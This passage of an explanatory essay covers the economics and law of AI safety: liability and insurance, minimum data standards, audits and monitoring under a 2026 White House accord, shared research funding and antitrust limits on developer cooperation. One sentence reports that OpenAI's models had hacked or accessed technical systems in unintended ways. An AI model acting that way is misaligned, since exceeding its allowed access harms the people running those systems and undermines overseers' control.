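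Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer might even oppose some safety research, because courts could adopt a better safeguard as the new standard and hold every client that lacked it liable. Trout therefore favours combining the mandate with strict liability.

Insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to help them set premiums. At first they might base premiums on the size of a developer's operations and the industries it serves. This would give developers some reason to deploy dangerous systems less widely, but little reason to make each one safer.

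### Minimum standards for clients and providers

A minimum standard can protect people even if nobody could successfully sue. Tsoy examines two kinds, one for companies that sell products built on an AI model and one for the model's provider. In Tsoy's model, neither standard reduces the total safety work behind a product, although other researchers found in an earlier model that weak rules could backfire.

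In the earlier example, each of eight travel agencies wanted six units of useful safety data at $1 million a unit. The provider's work was worth two units, so each agency collected the other four itself. Suppose that each agency's yearly accident costs equal $36 million divided by its total units of useful data. With six units, that is $6 million a year at first.

A rule that requires each agency to have at least five units of data changes nothing, because each already has six. If the minimum is eight, each agency spends $2 million more on data and saves $1.5 million on accidents. The chatbot is then worth $500,000 less to each agency, and the provider bears half of that loss through lower fees. The rule is still worthwhile if accidents cost the agencies' customers as much as they cost the agencies and the customers are not compensated, because the customers then also save $1.5 million per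 agency. A minimum of 20 units would make the chatbot worth $9.8 million less to each agency, and some might stop using it.

The results are quite different if the rule applies to the provider.

| Minimum for the provider, units | Provider spends, $ million | Each agency adds, units | Useful data behind each product, units | Provider's net gain from safety work, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
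| None (it chooses 4) | 3 | 4 | 6 | +1 |
| 16 | 15 | 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 36 | 35 | 0 | 6 | −15 |
| 64 | 63 | 0 | 8 | −37 |

A minimum of 16 units lowers the cost of the safety work but doesn't make the products safer, because the agencies collect less data themselves. Products become safer only when the minimum exceeds 36 units, and by then the provider is losing a lot of money on safety. It will leave the market if the rest of its business with the agencies earns less than it loses on safety. The agencies might then switch to an AI model with less safety training, a possibility that Tsoy's economic model doesn't include because it has only one provider.

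A subsidy could reduce this risk, and Tsoy suggests that a tax on the companies involved might help pay for it. Moving from 4 to 16 units costs the provider $4 million and leaves each agency $1 million better off. A tax of $600,000 on each agency would cover the provider's loss and still leave every agency better off. The government would have to know roughly how much useful work the provider could do, which is harder than setting a minimum.

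Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes. Protection against a pandemic is harder to measure than the amount of data for a travel chatbot, so regulators of the leading models rely more on tests and audits.

### Audits and the White House accord

The European Union already has binding rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites Article 55 of its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. A one in seven chance of paying it would justify spending €200 million on compliance.

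The main American effort so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and appoint an independent committee of directors to oversee the results. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's models had done two months earlier.

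The accord has no penalties and, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*, doesn't create a common auditor or set a single testing method. Companies can therefore choose their auditors, who may go easy on a client to keep its business. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A legal duty, such as the one in Illinois SB 315, would make it harder for a company to abandon its audits when they became inconvenient, but such a duty would still need competent auditors with full access to the models.

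An audit can make one company's models safer without other developers learning anything from it. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. If an auditor finds a flaw in a widely used safeguard, the client can repair its own system while its rivals keep relying on the flawed version. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, but they don't have to discuss failures at those meetings. A government that wants other developers to learn from audits has to separately require companies to share the findings, and let auditors leave out details that would help attackers.

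Binding standards can still encourage research indirectly. If every developer must pass a difficult test, more of them will pay for a method that helps them pass. But once they can pass, the standard gives them no reason to look for anything better.

The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each developer still gains by going faster. The table shows what happens if audits force all three developers to spend more of their computing on safety.

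| Computing spent on safety | Capability research when developers race | Chance of catastrophe when they race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Developers respond to extra safety by speeding up, including when audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in that productivity would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers didn't speed up. But they raise capability research to 61% of their computing, so the chance falls only to 66%.

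Gan's model probably exaggerates this response. In the bottom row, safety and capability research together use all the computing, leaving none for customers. Developers accept this only because the model gives them no income from serving customers while they race. Gan also doesn't model the audits themselves. If an auditor found a serious fault and the company spent three months fixing it before training its next AI model, the audit would slow it down. The accord commits companies to fixing the problems they find, but doesn't require them to stop work in the meantime.

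### Sharing the cost of research

Suppose a research project costs $20 million and would be worth $6 million to each of five developers. None of them would do it alone. If all five share the cost, each pays $4 million and gains $2 million. But if one refuses, the other four can pay $5 million each and still gain $1 million, so each would rather be the one that refuses.

The group could withhold the results from anyone who doesn't pay. That would give every developer a reason to join, but if one stayed out anyway, its models would lack the safeguard and the public would be less protected. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would let the group publish the results without giving developers a reason to stay out, because any developer that refused would end the project and lose its own $2 million gain. But a single developer with no interest in the project could then block it.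 Requiring only four signatures would remove that veto but bring back the temptation to let the others pay.

The main organization for this kind of cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, which began with just over $10 million, partly from donors. That is less than a third of what Britain's Alignment Project has raised, and very little for companies of this size.

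In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about risks. Felstead found very few public details about how this works, so outsiders can't judge how much the members learn from one another. Felstead's list of members included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer, which is a serious gap if one badly guarded model is enough to cause a disaster.

Felstead thinks developers could achieve more by working together directly. They could pool computing power, report accidents to each other, or build models for testing safeguards. The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise in 2025 covered only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would give developers time to fix the problems their rivals found, but companies may be reluctant, partly because it would also show those rivals what they planned to release next.

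### Competition law

Cooperation between rivals can also be illegal. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the damage to it.

Lower risk to strangers doesn't fit easily into that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. Developers who have good reason to cooperate because their work benefits others may therefore not be able to rely on that benefit as a defence in court.

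Felstead expects most joint safety research to be legal, including when developers test one another's models and share accident reports. But an investigation is expensive, and private companies can sue even if the government doesn't object. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk for research ventures. Courts must judge a contract for such a venture by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

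That protection doesn't extend to restrictions on selling products, so it may not cover an agreement to pause development. Felstead compares four ways developers might pause after one of them discovers a dangerous capability.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides independently | Low |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause if anyone's model fails | Substantial, though the developers would have a better defence |
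| A law requires the pause | None under the Sherman Act |

Developers can therefore share research fairly safely, but they take a much bigger legal risk if they agree to slow down. In Gan's model, slowing down together reduces the danger most. Gan thinks the law could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm that Gan cites says even the White House accord may raise competition concerns, because the signatories have promised to set standards together.

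In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines that presumed some cooperation to be legal, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines would probably not have helped the leading AI developers much, because they protected only groups with no more than 20% of a market, or research ventures with at least three independent competitors doing similar work. Felstead suggests new guidelines written for AI safety, although these wouldn't stop private lawsuits. When Gan wrote in November 2026, it was still unclear whether a common rule on speed would be legal.

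Companies can use what they call safety cooperation to avoid making improvements, which is a good reason not to exempt all of it from antitrust law. In 1969 the American government accused the country's largest carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers that set safety standards together could agree on easy ones, and under a negligence rule those standards could protect them in court.

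A narrower antitrust exemption would let developers exchange safety information without letting them agree on how little safety to provide. Congress created one for information about cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for advanced AI models. It would protect companies that share information or help each other to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from these models. It would also let the government ask a court to stop any cooperation that harmed competition.
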